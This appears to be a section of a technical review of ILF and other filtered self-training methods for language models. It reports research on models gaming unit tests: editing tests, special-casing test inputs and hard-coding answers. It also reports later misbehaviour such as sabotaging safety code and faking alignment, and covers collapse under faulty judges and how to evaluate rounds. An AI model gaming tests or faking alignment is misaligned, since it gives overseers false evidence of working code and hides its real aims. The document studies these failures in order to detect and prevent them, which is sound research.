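In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured exploitation by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real multi-file software), and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests require different answers to the same input. They instructed models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as exploitation.

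GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The 76% may include cases where the model took the changed test to mean that the description was out of date. That explanation is much less plausible when two tests contradict each other.

More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing special cases for the tests into their code.

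Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The table shows exploitation rates on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
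| Option to stop and report a faulty task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so both changes gave it an acceptable way to fail. ILF's refinement model has no such option. A team could add one and send the tasks the model reports to a person who can correct the tests.

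Hiding the tests reduced successful exploitation to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped models from changing them, though models could still write special cases for the test inputs. ILF's mix of visible and withheld tests is a reasonable compromise if the feedback doesn't reveal the withheld ones.

Models exploited the tests somewhat more often when they could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, with the average rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rising from 33% to 38%. Anthropic described a similar pattern in its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model occasionally returned expected values directly or modified the tests, typically after several general solutions had failed. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes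 the company as saying that user testing had missed the behaviour because it was infrequent in normal use.

Anthropic has since measured this with its own impossible tasks, though it had to correct some of the figures in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos Preview, that model exploited the tests on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged this. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models.

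None of these figures measures how often models exploit tests on ordinary tasks, where a real solution is available. They are most relevant to the tasks that ILF collects, which the model has already failed 30 times and whose tests may be wrong. They also come from models much more capable than CodeGen-Mono. Using a recent model to write refinements would produce better repairs, but might also produce more exploits.

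### From a few bad examples to a habit

Khalifa and colleagues tested what happens when a filter based on passing tests lets a few exploits into the training data. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It received one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and could edit both. The team could check the arithmetic separately, so they could count exploits exactly.

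The team first had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, passed by tampering with the files. The team then fine-tuned smaller open models on the whole set and continued training them with GRPO, rewarding any solution that passed.

Straight after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever exploited the tests. Several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with an exploitation rate of 96%. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of the eight models learned to exploit the tests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. When the team removed the 1.2% from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploitation rate stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

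ILF is open to the same problem, since one exploit among its 78 programs would be 1.3% of the training set, though it is doubtful that one example could have the same effect as 190. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. The model generally started exploiting the tests earlier when more of the solutions were exploits.

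The paper concludes that the share of exploits matters rather than the number, but in this design the two rise together. Comparing the two experiments gives the conclusion some support. Llama 3.2 3B exploited the tests less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 exploits among 15,599 solutions, but about 80% of the time after training on only 100 among 2,000. The experiments also differed in the amount of training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

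Some models resisted. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after training on the contaminated data, and Khalifa and colleagues can only guess why.

The habit also spread to other tasks. Among HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, the share that the team's monitoring model judged to be exploits rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to disable the test on the puzzles but hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so they had apparently learned a general tendency to exploit tests as well as a particular trick.

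Learning to exploit tests may affect a model's behaviour beyond code. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models learned to exploit coding tasks during reinforcement learning. In unrelated settings, the models then cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety-related code and pretended to share their developers' aims. Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on exploits of harmless tasks also led to wider misbehaviour, but most of their training examples were deliberate exploits. Neither result shows that a handful of exploits in an ILF training set would cause wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that one proposed safeguard, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, did not prevent such effects.

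### When the prompt changes between generation and training

A model may learn to exploit the tests even when every exploit has been removed from its training data. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with tests, one of which was wrong, and a prompt that urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing. The model special-cased 28% of the time. The study then kept only solutions with no special cases, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 with that prompt removed.

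The fine-tuned model exploited the tests more often than the original model did on new problems of the same kind. Exploitation fell when the team kept the prompt in place during training. The training examples included the model's reasoning, and half of them mentioned the tests, so training without the prompt probably taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to.

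Like ILF, this is supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, with part of the prompt removed before training. But ILF removes a failed program and a criticism, neither of which encourages exploitation. Another difference is that ILF's code experiment trained on programs alone, without reasoning. Commenters on the post suggested repeating its experiment that way, and one predicted that most of the effect would vanish. The risk of exploitation would be greater if ILF used a modern refinement model that writes out its reasoning, especially if the feedback focused on which tests had failed.

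The effect also depends on the starting model. The same data made GPT-4o exploit the tests more and GPT-4.1 less, because GPT-4.1 already exploited them at a high rate. But in every model tested, removing the prompt led to a higher rate of exploitation than keeping it.

The opposite change, asking for the exploit during training, can reduce exploitation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on MBPP solutions that were all hard-coded, with one test visible and two hidden, much as in ILF. Ordinary training taught the model to hard-code. When the training prompts explicitly asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model later hard-coded less under normal prompts. With two of the four wordings tried, it also solved more tasks than before training.

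Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code, while the prompt's explicit request accounted for the hard-coding. An ILF team that couldn't check every refinement could add a similar request for hard-coding to its training prompts. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, adding the request did not significantly harm performance when the training data were clean. It would only supplement reading the refinements, because the wording mattered and some exploitation could remain.

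### What happens over successive rounds?

Filtered self-training can make a rare exploit common even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model exploits the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its ordinary attempts pass 40% of the time. If the model reproduces the accepted attempts exactly and its ordinary pass rate stays at 40%, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 2.5. Exploits would make up 6% of attempts after two rounds and 50% after five. If ordinary attempts passed 80% of the time instead, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

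In ILF, this compounding depends on whether the team replaces the refinement model between rounds. If the team uses the same refinement model in every round, its tendency to exploit the tests doesn't grow, because it never trains on the accepted programs. If the team replaces it each round with the latest fine-tuned model, exploits that pass the filter influence the next set of refinements. Keeping the same refinement model is therefore safer in this respect, but that model can't improve from round to round.

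*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on successive rounds of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered multiple-choice questions designed so that the highest-scoring answer was often not the honest or helpful one, for example because it flattered the user. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per question, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. On four sets of new tasks, the model then exploited the scoring 2.6 times as often as before training, with increases of 1 to 19 percentage points.

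The model's reasoning also referred more often to how an evaluator would judge its answer, which could explain why exploitation carried over to new tasks. The experiment shows that repeated filtered fine-tuning can spread exploitation. It can't be used to estimate the rate of exploitation under ILF, because every training question rewarded exploitation, the exploits were easy, and the filter was a scoring rule rather than a set of unit tests.

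*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) studied a method closer to ILF's repair step. GPT-4o-mini reflected on its earlier attempts and tried again, and was then fine-tuned on the outputs that earned high rewards. This may have taught the model to exploit its tasks more than ordinary filtered self-training did, possibly because repeated attempts give a model more chances to find what the reward fails to measure. ILF's human critics should steer repairs towards the real task, but the experiment suggests that replacing them with the model's own reflections on why it failed is risky.

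A team can't rely on the pass rate to detect when a model starts exploiting the tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that, in reinforcement learning, if two accounts of which accepted answers are correct both fit the filter's decisions, the training record is the same under either. The same is true of ILF, which records a pass both for a refinement that solves the task and for one that exploits the tests. To tell them apart, a team needs information from outside the filter, such as a person's review of the accepted refinements before training.

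## What happens over many rounds when a person or a model is the judge?

Essays, advice and customer service have no unit tests, so a person or a model has to judge the outputs, as a language model did when it selected refinements in ILF's summary experiment. Such judges tend to repeat their mistakes, for example when people thank an assistant that has failed them or a model approves its own errors. Each round then trains the model on some of those mistakes.

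In most experiments that run for long enough, the model improves at first and then gets worse. The declines have several causes, and in a few experiments the model kept improving until the experiment ended.

### A model that learns from its users every night

The longest test, in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), consisted of 127 runs that simulated between 6 days and a year of daily work. The models were Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, tiny by current standards. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and at night the model trained on those and on recent earlier ones. Each night was one round of continued fine-tuning, which changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

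Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model reads a request, searches and buys something. The score, from 0 to 100, is how well the purchase matches the request, averaged over 50 held-out tasks. The table shows the scores after 14 days, averaged over five runs (four for self-judgment alone).

| Who judged the attempts | What the judge knew | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
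| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | Nothing | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations between runs. By day 7, the models that judged themselves had reached 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but all nine runs then declined. In a separate set of five year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished the year at 5, with three of the runs ending at zero. A single run with true outcomes finished at 61.

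Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some of them meant to protect earlier learning. With self-judgment, all four declined in the second week.

Nearly all the improvement on WebShop came from the model learning one simple habit, finishing the purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall starting score of 13. After training with true outcomes, it bought something on 99% of tasks, and the purchases averaged 63. In the runs that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. A subtler skill might take longer to learn or to lose.

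The comparison with true outcomes isn't quite fair either, because the runs differed in more than the judge. Under every other judge, a rejected attempt got one retry with the user's comment as a hint, and an accepted retry joined the training data. This resembles ILF's repair step.

### When users are polite about failure

Kongsilp next gave the job of judging to a separate model, which was given the user's reaction but not what the shopping model had done. The judge stayed frozen during each run. An early version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly, averaging 39.7 on day 14 against 16.1 for self-judgment, but with only five runs each, the difference could be chance.

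More realistic users caused trouble. In one case the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. A newer version of the reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 points by the next morning and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 points.

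A rough calculation shows why the first night is dangerous. An untrained model buys nothing on about 24 of its 30 tasks, and about half of those users give up. In a later test, this reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, it would count about two of the first day's failures as successes. The model makes only about six purchases that day, and not all of them are good, so failures can easily outnumber real successes in the training data. Training on those failures makes the model buy less, which produces more polite give-ups for the reader to misread.

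Kongsilp's next reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was favourable. Misreadings of give-ups and polite complaints fell to 1.0%. The test wasn't independent, because the guide used to label the reader's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reaction. Still, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night, and its score fell to zero.

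The four successful runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 in the runs with true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined and suggests limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day to find out.

Overfitting is one possible explanation. Each night's training data held the latest 40 to 50 lessons. When two lessons were added a day, each stayed in the data for three weeks or more, compared with about two days when 20 were added. Earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains, but those runs lasted only 14 days.

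ILF's critics are less likely to cause this problem because they are paid to find faults. A team that used ordinary users' reactions instead would be much more exposed to it.

### When users can't see the result

In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees, whereas the shoppers knew what the model had bought. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and the two-question reader judged how each conversation ended. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but they were sincerely thanking the model for work it hadn't done.

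The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs. The models trained on airline and retail tasks but never on telecom tasks.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reader of reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
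| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reader of reactions | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

The larger model collapsed when it learned from customers' reactions. Accurate lessons didn't raise the overall score either. About three quarters of them came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, and the 1.7B model improved there but got worse at telecom. Changes under about 10 points are within the noise, so the fall in retail may not be real. The fall in telecom appeared in all six runs with true outcomes, and it fits the usual pattern of narrow training damaging other skills.

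### Do failures among the lessons explain the decline?

Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned anything, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1). This very strong correlation is partly due to 25 runs that used true outcomes, so they had no failures among their lessons and all scored about 62. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly distinguished good runs from bad ones.

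Kongsilp points out that the correlation is also partly circular, since a collapsed model has only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test because every run starts from about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs judged by a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never learned from anything.

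This is good evidence that a few bad training examples can ruin a small model when it has few others to learn from. It is weaker evidence about larger models, which may judge themselves better and usually train on more examples at a time. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp, the sole author, designed the ones on WebShop. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

### Training on the majority answer

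Another way to do without a judge, for maths problems, is to have the model answer each question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using reinforcement learning and 32 answers per question. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. But on a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

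This can happen because the reward goes to the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If 14 of the 32 answers agree and no other answer is as common, those 14 earn the reward. If all 32 agree, they all earn it. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues' model came close to doing this. It wrote nearly random text followed by an answer that hardly depended on the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

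Later studies suggest such declines are common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable only for a maths-specialised model trained on maths.

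Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) therefore tested confidence-based rewards. They helped early in training, but longer training risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

Small training sets were safer in He and colleagues' experiments. Over 600 steps, training with majority voting caused a collapse on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. With few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each, and the reward stops changing the model. This result doesn't mean ILF's 78-task training set is safe, because ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards its examples even after the model can reproduce them.

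### Why wrong majority answers can still help

On a single question, majority voting can only strengthen the answer the model already prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of this answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. This would seem to imply that a model whose majority answer is right on 66% of questions can never do better than 66%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this reasoning leaves out what the model learns from other questions. They cite an earlier experiment in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2%. In their measurements, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question when each update covers a large batch. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if each one pushes the model in a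 different direction.

For very large batches, the misdirected part of an update, relative to the correct update, approaches

ε (s_e / s_g) √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct updates for single questions. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors, and the correct updates, point in the same direction from one question to the next. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection disappears, however many labels are wrong.

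Wilson and colleagues tested this on one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B. In the table, agreement is the estimated cosine between the average update and the update that true labels would give. It is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are opposed.

| How the rewards differed from the true ones | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
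| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Errors that favoured short answers | 10% | 0.77 |
| Errors that favoured short answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| Errors that favoured short answers | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |

An estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Random errors left the direction intact, much as randomly flipping test results did little harm on MBPP. The direction was ruined by the same number of errors when they all followed the same rule.

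This may also explain why polite users did so much damage in Kongsilp's runs. Each time a user's giving up was misread, the error trained the model toward the same behavior, finishing without buying. The training sets were also so small that even unrelated errors would have had little chance of canceling out.

Wilson and colleagues found that majority voting's errors were close to random, but they followed training for only 20 steps, so their result may not conflict with the collapses. Over a stretch of nine steps, the errors had a small common direction and added up slightly faster than random ones would. That could matter after several hundred steps, although nobody has traced a collapse to it. By step 20, the majority answer of the model trained on true answers was right on 84.5% of held-out problems, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on majority labels.

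### When the model also writes the tasks

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written tasks as well. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions. Another, the Solver, answers each question several times and trains on its own most common answer. If a share s of the Solver's answers match the most common one, the Challenger earns min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers match. This keeps the questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, but an answer that only about half the attempts agree on is presumably a fairly unreliable training label.

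In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for five rounds and compared it with their own version. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, round three | R-Zero, round five | R-Diverse, round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

By round five of R-Zero, the smaller model had lost almost all of its gain and the larger one had lost part of its gain. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compared wording only within a single batch, so the Challenger could reuse old questions or repeat the same problem with new details. GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions to be equivalent to earlier ones at the start of the comparison and 84% at the end.

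R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, and R-Diverse compares these programs instead of the questions' wording. It also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. Removing the memory features lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1.

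R-Diverse still trains on majority answers, so unreliable labels can't be the whole reason for R-Zero's decline. They might become a problem later, because each round contained only 15 Solver updates, or 75 over five rounds, while Shafayat and colleagues' model took several hundred to peak. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of self-made labels rose over three rounds, but it might also fall later, since R-Zero still looked healthy at round three.

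### What does a fixed outside check add?

If the judge is frozen, the model can't improve its score by changing the judge's standards. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by collecting majority answers from the original model once and using those labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and performance was about as good. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model gave much less of the correct update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate. The model may learn more from fresh labels in the first few steps, but stored labels stay safe to train on for longer.

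A frozen judge can still be wrong. The reader that counted politeness as success never changed, yet it ruined three runs on the first night. Freezing a judge also doesn't supply information it lacks, such as what happened in an airline's database. The true outcomes in Kongsilp's experiments helped because they came directly from the purchase or the database, so neither the model's opinion nor the user's politeness could change them.

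He and colleagues argue that outside checks, such as running code or checking arithmetic, stay equally reliable however sophisticated the model becomes. That is true of an exact check of an arithmetic answer, but the HumanEval results showed that ordinary unit tests miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes.

A fixed judge may also limit progress once the model's outputs differ in ways that the judge can't detect. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore updated the judge along with a Challenger and a Solver. To label the judge's training data without relying on the judge itself, they assumed that the Solver's answer to a question was better than the Challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solved sub-problems was better than one written in a single attempt. The model kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar method declined after two.

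J-Zero shows that a judge can change without the loop failing, at least for ten rounds. However, its judge started as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the rankings it assumes won't hold for every pair of answers. As with a fixed outside check, the judge's current judgments don't determine what counts as a good answer.

A fixed check is also easier to repair. Kongsilp could run the old and new readers on the same 2,622 recorded reactions, count how many polite failures each accepted, and replace the worse one. If the judge changes every night, last week's measurement may no longer apply.

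## How can one tell that another round has stopped helping?

A model can keep improving on its filter's score while it gets worse at the real task. Three comparisons after each round should reveal this if the test is large enough. With the 100 test tasks in ILF's code experiment, a team could detect a ten-point gain but probably not a two-point gain, which is closer to what a later round is likely to add.

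### Three comparisons after each round

| Compare | Warning sign | Likely failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks with unseen tasks | Only the training score rises | Overfitting to the training tasks | Feedback on new tasks |
| Filter tests with hidden tests of the same tasks | More of the passing programs fail the hidden tests | False passes or test exploitation | Stronger tests, and people reading accepted programs |
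| The target benchmark with other kinds of task | Scores on the other tasks fall | Loss of other skills | Restarted fine-tuning, or old data in the mix |

In ILF, the model has already failed each training task 30 times, so its score on these tasks starts near zero and can hardly fall. A fairer comparison would set aside some of the failed tasks at random before anyone writes feedback on them.

The next table shows invented pass@1 figures for a model over four rounds. The training tasks here are the whole pool that the failures come from, including tasks the model could already solve.

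| Round | Training tasks, filter tests | Training tasks, hidden tests | Unseen tasks, hidden tests | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 26% | 40% |
| 1 | 48% | 43% | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 58% | 49% | 37% | 39% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 73% | 44% | 33% | 31% |

The model's score on the filter rose every round, but its score on the hidden tests rose for two rounds and then fell. If every program that passes the hidden tests also passes the filter, the share of filter-passing programs that are wrong was 10% before training and after round one, 16% after round two, 27% after round three and 40% after round four. This share is more informative than the gap in points between the two scores, which grew from 3 to 5 in round one only because more programs passed. Khalifa and colleagues also counted exploits only among programs that passed the visible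 tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise appear not to exploit them.

On the hidden tests, the gap between training and unseen tasks was 9 points after round one and 11 to 12 points after that. Overfitting to the training tasks therefore came early and doesn't explain the later decline. The filter is the most likely cause, since the share of wrong programs grew, although the fall on other tasks suggests some forgetting too. A team with these results should keep the round-two model and strengthen the tests before collecting more feedback.

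Real gaps between visible and hidden tests can be much larger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Letting agents revise their code for longer didn't reliably close the gap.

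Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, though some of it probably comes from the model's inability to make the features work together. Their hidden tests are also harder by design. For ILF, a gap that grows from one round to the next would be more worrying than a large but steady one.

### How much of a change is noise?

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 unseen tasks, and 36 pass. The usual formula, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100), or 4.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 45%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and they recommend Bayesian methods, among others.

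The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 6.8 points, so a new round would have to gain about 13 points to stand out. A team can reduce this noise in two ways. Sampling several programs per task averages out the luck of a single draw, but not the luck of which tasks are in the test. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each task, so that tasks which are easy or hard for both cancel out. With both remedies, the standard error of the difference follows

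SE² = (V + S/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of programs that each model writes per task. S is the variance that comes from sampling, added up over the two models. V measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, and extra samples can't reduce it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the distribution Beta(p, 1 − p) describes how pass rates vary between tasks for a model with average pass rate p. Under this distribution, half of the variance in a single-sample score comes from differences between tasks and half from sampling. The distribution also fits ILF well. From the ILF code model's pass@1 of 36%, it predicts a pass@10 of 69%, and the model reached 68%.

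The following table applies this pattern to two models that each pass about 36% of 100 tasks, assuming that the change in pass rate from one model to the next has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks.

| Method | Programs per task | Standard error of the difference | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1 | 6.8 points | 13 points |
| Unpaired | 30 | 4.9 points | 10 points |
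| Paired | 1 | 5.0 points | 10 points |
| Paired | 30 | 1.7 points | 3 points |

Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, are similar, at 11 points with neither remedy and 2 to 4 with both. The remedies require only computing time, so there is little reason to skip them.

An apparent gain from another round can reverse on a larger test set. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) put a language agent through two rounds of filtered self-training. In one of two modes of use, a round-two model led a round-one model by 74.5% to 68.5% on 200 test items but trailed on 448. Results on very small benchmarks are even less stable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points when only the random seed of the evaluation changed.

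A smooth curve of scores over several rounds can also mislead. Wang points out that every round is scored on the same questions, so the curve doesn't show whether the gain would hold on different ones.

Chance in training also affects a model's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between those runs than with any change of data or method in the study. Testing a single run more carefully cannot remove that uncertainty.

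### Picking the best round

Suppose a team tests five equally good checkpoints, each with a standard error of 4.8 points, and reports the best score. If the errors are independent, the best score will be 1.16 standard errors, or 5.6 points, above their true score on average, so the team would report a gain even though no checkpoint is better than the others.

The errors are usually correlated, because all the checkpoints are tested on the same tasks. If the five checkpoints have identical pass rates on every task and Wang's pattern holds, the overstatement falls to about 3.9 points. With 30 programs per task, it falls to about 0.7 points.

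Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of choosing a checkpoint in 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on maths. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test items. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other half. Choosing by validation loss, a common practice, gave a model 0.76 points worse than the last checkpoint.

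Within a round, keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default. Choosing between rounds can matter much more if the later models really have deteriorated, as in Lin's runs, where early stopping nearly doubled the 7B model's final score. Either way, the team should test the chosen model again on fresh tasks before reporting its score.

### How often can a team reuse the same test?

A team that tests every round on the same unseen tasks, and uses the results to decide whether to continue, gradually fits its decisions to those tasks. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) list checking a stopping condition among the causes of this problem. They demonstrated the problem using random labels, for which no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. From 10,000 variables, they selected 500 that happened to correlate with the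 labels in both the training set and the holdout set (the data kept back for testing). A classifier built from these variables scored over 63% on the holdout set.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout set. It compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. Analysts can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few involve overfitting.

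Thresholdout is poorly suited to ILF because the training score would probably be well above the holdout score in every round, which would use up the budget. However, Dwork and colleagues' guarantee also holds if the initial estimate comes from another source, such as a second validation set.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. The best score can rise by such a margin only a limited number of times, so competitors learn little about the test set from the leaderboard.

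With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For five rounds and 100 tasks, this is about 0.4, or 40 percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at ILF's scale, though following the rule is still a good habit.

In practice, reusing test sets has caused less overfitting than the theory might suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. Accuracy fell on the new images, but it fell less for later models, which is the opposite of what growing overfitting would produce. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that many models make similar predictions, which limits how far people can overfit to the test. Successive rounds of one model probably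 make similar predictions too.

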